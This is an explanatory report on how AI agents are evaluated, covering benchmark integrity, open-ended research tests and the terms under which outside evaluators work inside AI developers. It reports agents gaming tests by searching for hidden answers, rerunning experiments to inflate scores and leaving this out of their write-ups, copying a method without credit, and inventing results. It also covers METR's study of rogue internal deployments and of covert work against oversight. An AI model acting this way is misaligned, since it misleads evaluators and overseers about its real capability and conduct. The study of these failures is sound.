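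One of the tasks shows how strict a blocker can be. The agent has to write a new function for printing warnings and use it throughout a C++ project. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. The program's output is the same, but this fails a blocker because a later change to the function could send the lines to different places. In SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's engineers might well have called such a criterion too narrow. Here it fits the claim if the maintainer really would refuse the change. Another maintainer might have accepted it, and Cognition would need two maintainers to grade the same work independently to find out how often they disagree.

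Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version of the benchmark in October. It draws on 55% more projects than version 1.1 and has 43% more blocking criteria, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average. It also puts more weight on "thoroughness". If the instructions mention a bug in one part of the code and a related part has the same bug, the agent should fix both. This comes close to the wide tests that OpenAI criticised. Cognition argues that an agent can infer these requirements from the instructions and the code, whereas the SymPy task described only one of the three problems that its tests covered.

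### Cognition's scores and developers' scores

Cognition ranks its own model, SWE-2, on its own benchmark. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised the model in September as within one point of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode 1.1, at 64% lower cost. In late October, Cognition published scores for eight models on both versions. These are six of them:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall (points) |
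| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth of the eight, but Kimi K3, the model Cognition trained further to build SWE-2, fell just as far. SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on version 1.1 and by 6.2 points on version 2.0. If Cognition had gained that lead by fitting SWE-2 to the older version, the lead should have shrunk on the new tasks, unless they closely resemble the old ones. Publishing such a poor result for its own model also counts in Cognition's favour.

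Cognition paid for FrontierCode, chose the tasks, ran the models and decided what to publish. It competes with some of the companies whose models it ranks, and it also uses their models. Silas Alberti, Cognition's head of research and one of FrontierCode's creators, says in Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026) that Claude Fable 5 is the first Claude model he would trust to run overnight in Devin. Claude models have come first on FrontierCode. They may simply be the best at this work, so the result isn't evidence of bias, but outsiders can't rerun the tasks to check.

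Other websites may repeat the scores without independently confirming them. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, for example, takes its results from Cognition's leaderboard. The page also shows that Cognition used several harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and its own Devin.

Developers can also announce FrontierCode scores themselves, since Lu and colleagues opened the evaluation to every company that builds models. Before comparing such a score with Cognition's leaderboard, a reader needs to know whether Cognition or the developer ran the model, in which harness, and with how much reasoning. Cognition averages five runs at each level of reasoning effort and reports the best level, so a developer that ran each level once and chose the highest score would tend to report a higher one. Developers also choose which benchmarks to announce. Cognition's leaderboard at least shows the same benchmark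 for every model it lists, including models whose developers might have preferred to leave it out.

### Public and private tasks

Because the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are public, Bjarnason and colleagues could run the whole benchmark 120 times, and outsiders could find the repairs that passed without being correct. Zhu and colleagues chose only benchmarks with public code for their detailed assessment. A private benchmark may have just as many faults, but only its owner can look for them.

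Publishing a benchmark's tasks can make its scores unreliable, as happened with SWE-bench Verified, because models can then be trained on the tasks. Cognition has no plans to release FrontierCode's tasks, to prevent such contamination, and OpenAI now favours private tasks too. When tasks are private, the public has to trust that they are fair and that the owner hasn't trained its own model on them.

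Keeping tasks private only partly protects against contamination. FrontierCode's tasks come from real open-source projects, and models may have trained on those projects' code and later fixes. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project adopted, so remembering that change may not be enough to pass. Testing a closed model also requires sending the tasks to its developer's servers, and the evaluator has to rely on the developer's promise not to keep them.

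Agents may also search for the answer during a run, even when the tasks are new to them. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave models unseen coding problems in an environment from which the answers could not leak. Nearly every model still looked for the answers, mostly on the hardest problems. They searched the project's version history for the official fix, and some then searched the whole machine for hidden tests or a newer copy of the code. Gui thinks models learned this habit in training environments where the answers did leak. An evaluator who keeps the tasks secret but leaves the version history on the machine therefore still gives the agent a way to cheat. According to Epoch AI, Cognition gives a score of zero to any run it flags for unfair use of the internet.

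### Ways to combine secrecy with outside checks

An evaluator can publish some of the tasks and keep the rest private. Outsiders can then inspect the public tasks, and a model that does much better on them than on the private ones may have learned them. Suppose the evaluator randomly divides 400 tasks into 300 public and 100 private, and a model solves 80% of the public tasks and 70% of the private ones. The 95% margin of error on the difference is about 10 points, so this gap is at the edge of what chance could explain. Running an older model, trained before the tasks were published, would show whether the private tasks happened to be harder.

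In METR's data, Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell by 40% without the public tasks. SWE-bench Pro also has a public part, and OpenAI chose to report results on that part. Outsiders can rerun those tasks, but they are also the easiest for a model to learn.

Developers could also keep the tasks private while they are in use and publish them once a new version replaces them. Cognition could do this with FrontierCode 1.1, as long as version 2.0 doesn't reuse its tasks. If it also published the code the agents wrote, outsiders could grade SWE-2's work again and see whether they got 50.0%. To prove that nobody had altered the tasks in the meantime, Cognition would have needed to publish a digital fingerprint of them when it announced the score. However, a customer who chose SWE-2 in September because of its score would have paid for it before learning of any error.

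A third party could instead hold the tasks, run every developer's model under the same conditions, and let outside experts read a sample in confidence. It could also pass the sealed package to a second team, which would try to reproduce the result while keeping the tasks private. This arrangement seems the most promising for results that affect a release decision, because the check can happen before the decision. It would cost more than the other two, and developers would have to give both teams access to their models.

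The third party's funding also matters. The clearest dispute concerns FrontierMath, Epoch AI's test of advanced mathematics, which consists of problems rather than long agent tasks. Epoch AI, a nonprofit and not a developer, drew criticism for its delay in disclosing that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, according to a news item listed in Feedbagel's *FrontierCode*. Developer funding doesn't make a benchmark worthless, since good tasks are expensive to produce. But if the developer that paid can also read the problems and solutions, its own model's score needs more scrutiny than its rivals' scores. Whoever holds the tasks should state, with the first published score, who paid for them, who has seen them, and whether the score comes from tasks the funder has never seen.

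## Open-ended research tasks that are hard to repeat

A program can score a repair to the calendar library because somebody already knows what a working repair should do. A new research question has no known answer, so experts have to judge what the agent produced. Many forecasts of very rapid AI progress assume that agents will soon do AI research. In 2026, two groups tested whether agents could do such research, and each used up its research questions.

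### Rediscovering a human method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently invented. That method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours (one graphics chip running for 125 days) and no internet access. They had to come up with ideas, implement them, run the experiments and decide when to stop.

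SDPO, a method developed by humans, improves on an existing baseline. Epoch AI measured how much of that improvement each agent achieved. For example, if the baseline scores 50% and SDPO scores 60%, an agent whose method scores 53.5% has achieved 35% of the improvement.

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35%. But its method slowed training considerably, and part of its gain came from practices that Epoch AI ruled out. When Epoch AI compared methods after similar training times and left out those practices, Sol's share fell to 15%, and that remainder apparently came from copying older methods it already knew. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

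The main practice that Epoch AI ruled out was repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best result. If scores in the example vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of five runs of a useless method will score, on average, about 1.2 points above the method's true level, which is 12% of the human gain. Both agents wrote in their reasoning that the reruns would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

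Sol left the reruns out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only briefly. Both described in detail methods that had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work those methods built on. A judge who read only the write-ups would have given both agents too much credit.

By the time Epoch AI finished its report, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, but it built its method from a partial copy of SDPO without saying so, and it searched the starting code for the name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result, so the models still had difficulty implementing a known idea, but the task no longer measured whether the newest models could invent it.

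Fable 5's failure may reveal little about what Anthropic's own staff could do with an unrestricted version. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 refused some outside testers' prompts or passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic had also deliberately limited the model's abilities in advanced AI research.

### Two unpublished papers

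Epoch AI could calculate a score because SDPO improves a known metric. Much research has no such metric. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. They then asked the papers' authors to review the results.

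The first question was whether researchers can break down a language model's persona, meaning its stable habits of behaviour, into traits they can measure and control by changing the model's weights. For the second, the agent had to design an alarm for when TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, becomes less accurate on new data. The alarm had to work without the correct answers for that data.

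Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. It had a machine with full web access, $3,000 for calls to the model, separate credits for GPUs and, after an extension, six days. The agents read the literature, debugged their rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, 9 expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, but the agents had little trouble with the engineering.

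The research was much weaker. The Personas agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The TabPFN agent tried and dropped six approaches in its first 14 hours, then argued that no alarm of the kind requested could work. Each agent had spent less than half of its model budget when it finished.

One author of each original paper wrote the review:

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
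| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, objected that the agent had picked its five main traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) without a principled reason. The agent had trained the model on text typical of each trait, then measured the trait largely by counting words typical of it, a test that a model can pass by picking up vocabulary. Africa did find it interesting that a model could adopt the style of a misaligned model without giving misaligned answers.

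Viet Nguyen's main objection to the TabPFN paper was that a few failed attempts can't show that something is impossible. The agent also proposed a more general alarm, which Nguyen thought duplicated published work. This alarm scored 0.76 on artificial data and 0.60 on real data, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Kirgis and colleagues then ran the TabPFN question again with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Sol spent its $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused, the reverse of what Opus 4.8 had done. It did find a real dataset, but its experiments were also too small and it made no new contribution. This result makes it less likely that OpenClaw caused the earlier failure, although it is only one more run by the same team on one of the same questions.

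### Whether the original authors are independent judges

Africa and Nguyen work at AISI and the University of Toronto, and neither is employed by an AI developer. Grants from Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences paid for the project, though OpenAI supplied the credits for testing Sol. The judges rejected Anthropic's model and were independent of the company.

But they were not detached from the outcome. Both had spent months answering the same question in their own way and knew that an AI had written the paper. They are also coauthors of the evaluation and helped word its questions and set its budgets. Stephan Rabanser, another author of the original TabPFN paper, is on the core team that ran the evaluation.

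Africa's review includes a side comment, not meant for a formal review, that the agent's paper "misses the point of our paper". But the agent had never seen that paper and was free to answer the question differently.

Even so, bias probably didn't decide these two verdicts. The main objections are specific enough for a reader to check against the papers. Both papers also broke the conference's nine-page limit, which would have led to rejection without review. AI reviewers that saw only the finished PDFs raised many of the same points, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, and because the test included no good paper, Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether that reviewer recognised bad work or rejected everything.

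Bias would matter more with a borderline paper. An author might undervalue a good answer that competes with their own, or recommend one because it agrees with them. Each paper has only one written review, so nobody can measure how much another expert would have disagreed.

Anonymous peer review has different faults. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject. The disagreement is larger as a share of accepted papers. If each committee accepts 24 of 100 papers and they disagree about 24, the second committee rejects half of the papers that the first accepted.

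A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that are accepted. If reviewers accept 10% of poor papers, a developer that submits 20 poor papers has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

Epoch AI has its staff grade AI models on tasks from their own jobs, such as graphic design and planning research, by the standards they apply to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. The test covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The staff know what good work looks like, but they are also judging whether a machine could replace them.

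### The case for open-world evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues' test is what *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) calls an open-world evaluation. The evaluator gives an agent one or a few long, messy tasks in a real setting and closely studies what happened, instead of averaging scores over hundreds of tasks. The paper argues that benchmarks favour work that is easy to specify, grade and train for, which can make models look better than they are in practice. Low budgets and short time limits can make them look worse.

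In the first test by CRUX, the 17-researcher collaboration behind the paper, an agent built a breathing-exercise app and published it in Apple's App Store with almost no help, for about $1,000. It made two errors. The researchers told Apple about the result before publishing it, because it suggests that agents could soon flood the store with apps. A coding benchmark could have shown that an agent can write such an app, but not that it can get the app through Apple's submission process.

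How well agents do on research tasks depends heavily on what the evaluator leaves open. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight fixed research problems. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent carried them out. Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the best human expert on each problem, reaching the same scores with 2.3 times less computing on average (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Sherburn's problems had a score to measure progress, whereas the agents in the shadow evaluation had to judge for themselves whether they had answered the question, and they judged this badly. The comparison isn't exact, because Opus 5.5 is newer than the model Kirgis and colleagues tested.

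Numerical scores also depend on the evaluator's judgement about what to measure. In *TasteVal*, the leading models' performance has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025 when measured by computing saved, but about every 14.6 months when measured by final score.

Reading transcripts closely can explain a result. Kirgis and colleagues found from the transcripts that the agents had given up on their best ideas early. In five cases, a helper agent had invented or misreported results, and the main agent caught this each time. A fault in OpenClaw had also forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and 5 in the Personas run, and the agent lost some of its memory of earlier work at each restart. The team doubts that the fault mattered much, because the two papers were about equally poor.

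### Objections to small, real-world tests

Two failures are weak evidence of how often an agent would succeed. An agent that could answer 77% of such questions would still fail two in a row about 5% of the time. Before the experiment, twelve collaborators estimated the chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, with a median of 30%. If that were right for both questions, two rejections would happen 49% of the time, so the result should hardly have changed a 30% estimate. The repeated pattern of failure, such as dropping ideas after tiny experiments, is better evidence because it also appeared in the pilot runs and in Sol's run.

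A single success can also mislead. In *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026), an agent beat a published method in one run, but agents did so unreliably. In *Beyond Final Scores*, which covers 36 automatically scored research tasks, the strongest and weakest of seven models differed by 0.237 in average score over three runs but by only 0.122 in best score. An evaluator who ran each model once might have ranked some of them wrongly. In the same study, language-model judges assessed the best solution for each model and task, and classed only 3 of the 252 as new approaches.

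People may also step in during a long run. Kirgis and colleagues did so three times, to work around the fault in OpenClaw, to allow an extra 24 hours, and to ask the agents to rewrite papers that were too hard to read. They had also tested earlier setups on the same two questions and then improved the harness, though they kept their changes general. All of this should have helped the agents, which makes the failures more convincing. If the papers had succeeded, a critic could reasonably have asked how much the human help contributed.

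Researchers make judgements at every stage, from choosing questions to reading transcripts. Some of the core team are known for arguing that AI is unlikely to improve itself into runaway superintelligence soon, and the paper says this could have affected the design and interpretation. The coauthors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, reasoned badly or got locked into early conclusions. The answer matters for automation, since better instructions might fix locking into early conclusions more easily than a lack of creativity.

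Finally, a task is hard to repeat cleanly once its answer is published. The Personas paper is now public, so outsiders can check the grading on that question, but a newer model may have learned from the paper and an agent with web access could look it up. The TabPFN paper was still unpublished when Kirgis and colleagues reported their results, so they withheld the agent's paper and detailed logs for that question. The team could still repeat that test, but outsiders could not fully check the grading.

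### What can replace exact repetition

Some safeguards have to be in place before the run. The evaluator can register a plan that states the question, the budget, the number of runs, what counts as success and when people may intervene. For example, if Epoch AI's plan had specified how to treat slower training, nobody could suspect Epoch AI of choosing 15% over 35% after seeing both figures. Kirgis and colleagues collected predictions in advance, which shows what people expected but didn't limit what the team could do later. The team decided on the extra 24 hours after seeing that the agents had graded their own papers as weak rejections.

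Using judges who don't know which paper came from an agent would address the worry that the original authors are biased. An evaluator could give three experts in the field the agent's paper, the human paper on the same question and a few other submissions, all in the same format. The experts' scores for the human papers would also show whether they can recognise good work. The judging has to happen before the human paper becomes public, or the experts may have read it. They may still recognise an agent's prose, so the evaluator should ask them to guess the origin of each paper and report how often they were right. The original authors could review the agent's paper separately, because they may notice errors that other experts miss. Comparing their scores with those of the blinded judges would give a first estimate of their bias.

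A log of human help lets readers decide how much of the result to credit to the agent. It should record what each person did and when, and whether the help was specific to the question. The evaluator can also save the agent's work before and after each intervention and have judges grade both versions. Kirgis and colleagues kept the papers from before and after the rewrite, so it is possible to check whether clearer writing would have changed the verdict.

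Published transcripts let a second team check for unreported help, inflated results and misread failures. Epoch AI needed transcripts to discover the reruns that the agents played down in their write-ups. If a transcript would reveal an unpublished paper, the evaluator can show the transcript to an outside reader in confidence and release it once the paper is out. But rereading a transcript can't show what the agent would do on another question.

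To replicate the conclusion, another team would have to set a fresh task of the same kind. New unpublished papers keep appearing, so the team could recruit willing authors and follow the same written rules. It should choose at random from the papers on offer, because picking questions that seem suitable or unsuitable for an agent could determine the result in advance.

Fresh questions may be easier or harder than the old ones. If a new model succeeds where Opus 4.8 failed, it may be more capable, or its questions may have been easier. Running Opus 4.8 on the new questions too would distinguish between these explanations, as long as Anthropic still offers the model.

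By a standard formula, an evaluator would need about 17 questions to have an 80% chance of distinguishing an agent that succeeds on 10% of questions from one that succeeds on 50%. At $3,000 per run, testing two agents on all 17 would cost about $102,000 for the models alone. Experts would also have to review 34 papers, and each review can take days.

Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with more papers and newer models, and have invited researchers who disagree with them to collaborate. A team that expects AI to automate research soon would be especially useful, because it would be motivated to find a harness and instructions that work. If its agents' papers still failed with blinded judges, the first team's expectations could not explain the failure.

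## What outside evaluators may examine and publish

Kirgis and colleagues did not need Anthropic's permission to test Claude Opus 4.8, because Anthropic sells access to it. Evaluators need permission to test a model before its release or a model that a developer keeps for its own staff, and they usually have to accept conditions. METR lists 15 reports of model evaluations since March 2023, and it worked with a developer on 12 of them. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download.

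Four arrangements from 2026 show what developers ask for in return. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. In June, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving "employee-like access" to the company. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced four organisations that would work inside OpenAI: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models.

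| Term | Four-company pilot, February–March | GPT-5.6 Sol, June | METR at Anthropic, October | Four assessors at OpenAI, November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | METR chose the subject and worked out the process with the companies | METR chose to test ability more than behaviour | METR assesses risk, starting with how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | OpenAI agrees a subject with each assessor |
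| Access | Each company's best internal models, their raw reasoning and unpublished information | Two versions of the model, raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire | Six METR staff use Anthropic's workspace, equipment and internal tools | Selected models, records and documents |
| Payment | None | None | None, but free tokens | None for METR or Transluce, but OpenAI covers Transluce's computing |
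| Review before publication | One week's notice of a draft, with no right to approve it | OpenAI must approve the post | Anthropic has no veto over conclusions | OpenAI sees Transluce's report in advance, but Transluce has editorial control |
| Redaction | Each company can remove its own non-public information | OpenAI can block conclusions that depend on non-public information | Anthropic can remove any non-public information | OpenAI can ask assessors to remove confidential information |
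| Withdrawal | Any company can leave silently until it approves the release of its information | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |

### Confidentiality and the right to block a conclusion

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) includes sample excerpts from the company's contracts with outside testers. One clause requires a tester to get written approval before publishing anything. Another makes the tester's results and the terms of the contract confidential. Results from any model version that OpenAI hasn't released by the planned publication date also count as OpenAI's confidential information.

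If an evaluator gives the calendar-library repair to two versions of a model in May, OpenAI might start selling one in June and never release the other, which has no safeguards. From June, the results for the first version no longer count as results from a non-public model, but the evaluator still needs approval to publish them. The results for the version without safeguards stay confidential, even though such a version is often the better guide to what a model can do. Under another excerpt, most confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the model will probably be obsolete.

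METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI gave METR the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, and reviewed METR's post before publication. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material and would not judge METR's safety conclusions. METR says it did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review. It may also publish any part of the evaluation that depends only on information that has since become public.

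Legally, however, OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. This power mattered more for Sol than it would have for a model with a clear score, because METR had no usable time horizon and based its main judgement partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. If those scores were not yet public, OpenAI could have blocked the judgement. An informal understanding works well while a report is reassuring, as this one mostly was, but a finding that threatened a release would test it much harder.

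### How companies could affect the four-company pilot

METR assessed whether companies' internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR its most capable internal models and told it how staff used and monitored them. METR ran its own tests and used the results and this information to write a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust.

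The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But METR also says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability, and describes several ways the companies could affect what readers learned.

Any participant could leave for any reason, without public notice, until it had approved the release of its information. The report names four companies, and readers can't tell whether a fifth began and left. Suppose ten companies join such an exercise, and three learn from their private reports that their monitoring is poor and leave. The public report would then describe only the seven companies with good monitoring, and readers would overestimate the industry's monitoring even if every sentence in the report were true.

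Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR promised to point out a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgement. Companies removed some interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and the report doesn't note where. If there is no warning, readers can infer that METR thought its conclusions were sound, but companies may still have removed information.

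A list of redactions can be informative even without the missing text. When a reader asked about METR's 2025 report on GPT-5, Sato, a METR staff member, listed what the report had left out: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato said none of this had affected METR's conclusions. Other evaluators would most want to see the reasoning extracts, since these could show whether the model had recognised the test or planned to cheat.

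METR sent the companies a draft one week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments, to improve accuracy or add information. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, in which a company may correct facts but has no say over conclusions.

METR's need for good relations with the companies had less visible effects. METR set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, although a reader deciding which company's agents to trust would want such comparisons. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment.

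A careful writer might well drop a weak criticism of anyone. But if METR removed weak criticisms of the companies and kept equally weak praise, the report would lean towards the companies even though each decision looked reasonable. An evaluator could check for this by asking an outside reader to compare the private drafts with the public report and count the changes in each direction.

### METR's reasons for accepting these terms

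METR thinks it is valuable for developers to be able to share technical details with an evaluator in confidence, so it considers checking a report for accidental disclosures very reasonable. It also wants to try different forms of outside evaluation without the added friction of a formal oversight relationship, and it warns readers of the Sol report not to rely on that evaluation as oversight.

The pilot had no established process to follow. METR says the companies gave it more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier outside evaluations. It offered the silent exit partly to maintain its working relationships. Without that option, some companies might have refused to join, leaving METR with less to report. One reader of METR's summary commented that an evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. This fairly describes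 METR's bargaining position, because a developer that loses one evaluator can turn to another or rely on its own staff.

METR has publicly criticised a partner with which it has good relations. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used Opus 4.6, but the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and the summary counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion only because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

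METR published its original review alongside a second version that accounted for changes Anthropic planned to make, so readers can see what METR thought before Anthropic responded. Few other reports on AI models offer this, and it would suit agent tests well. An evaluator could publish its first draft, the developer's comments and the final version together, with only confidential details redacted.

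### METR's staff inside Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to give embedded evaluators the same kind of ongoing access as an employee. They would check whether the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It therefore lets evaluators see the information and publish their reasoned conclusions.

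*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the evaluators' conclusions. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) stresses that the company can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. METR's first report from the arrangement shows how the two rules work together.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They began the work before Anthropic announced it. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would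 not have surprised them.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and to say whether its findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

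This arrangement lets METR report bad news but prevents readers from checking it. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. A second team's reading would be especially useful for evidence like this, but only Anthropic can provide it. The published benchmark analysis gives some idea of how far two teams might differ. METR's main estimate of the speed-up in benchmark scores was 1.9 times, while other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9.

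On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic probably didn't welcome that conclusion, but it didn't stop METR from publishing it, which is some evidence that the rule against a veto works.

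Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. An embedded team can see transcripts, training records and internal tools that outsiders can't, but each of these makes its work harder for others to repeat. Anthropic could reduce this problem by admitting a second group later and giving it the same records and a written account of METR's method, without telling it METR's result beforehand. Anthropic is already working with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face. But if each studies a different risk, none will check METR's result.

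### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) reports both sides. OpenAI accuses the three of a "breach of trust" and says an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

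The three researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak, METR's technical contact at the company, says OpenAI objected to how Korbak had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was Korbak's job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The two accounts could both be partly true. A researcher whose job is to help an evaluator can still share something that company policy forbids, and a company can enforce that policy more strictly against staff it finds troublesome. To judge between the accounts, an outsider would need to know what Korbak told METR, which rule this broke, and how OpenAI had treated similar cases.

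Whichever account is right, the case could make evaluators' work harder. Staff can tell an evaluator that a test environment was faulty, that an earlier version of the model behaved differently, or that the company has better results from another harness. An employee who isn't sure which of these conversations could get them fired has good reason to avoid them all.

### The four agreements at OpenAI

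After OpenAI's own autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September that independent evaluators would receive employee-like access too. Later that month, OpenAI published the areas it wanted outside assessors to cover and the principles it wanted them to follow. It announced its first four agreements on 16 November, five weeks after the dismissals.

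Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's description of most of the work:

| Assessor | Subject | Arrangement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six staff for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | What a model's internal workings show during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |
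| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run, and a test of OpenAI's monitors may follow |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, with a broader assessment intended for early 2027 |

Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries tasks and learns from rewards based on its results. METR will have samples of the model's attempts, records of misbehaviour and versions of the model saved during this training. If a model learned to cheat halfway through, METR could look for when this began, which it couldn't do with only the finished model.

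Transluce will examine OpenAI's internal alignment tests, which few people outside the company have seen. By contrast, outsiders found the faults in SWE-bench Verified and CORE-Bench because those tests were public. Transluce can look at many transcripts from earlier runs and use some of its own tools and tests on the models, but *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.

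Goodfire's role looks different from the others'. Mowshowitz thinks it resembles contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Work done mainly for the developer can still make models safer, but the public should not count it as an independent check unless Goodfire controls what it publishes.

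In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, criticises the agreements as very narrow in scope. Von Arx says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, who help assessors find blind spots, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and their subjects but agrees that the terms don't meet Altman's promise, and reports that former OpenAI safety researchers called the terms unacceptable.

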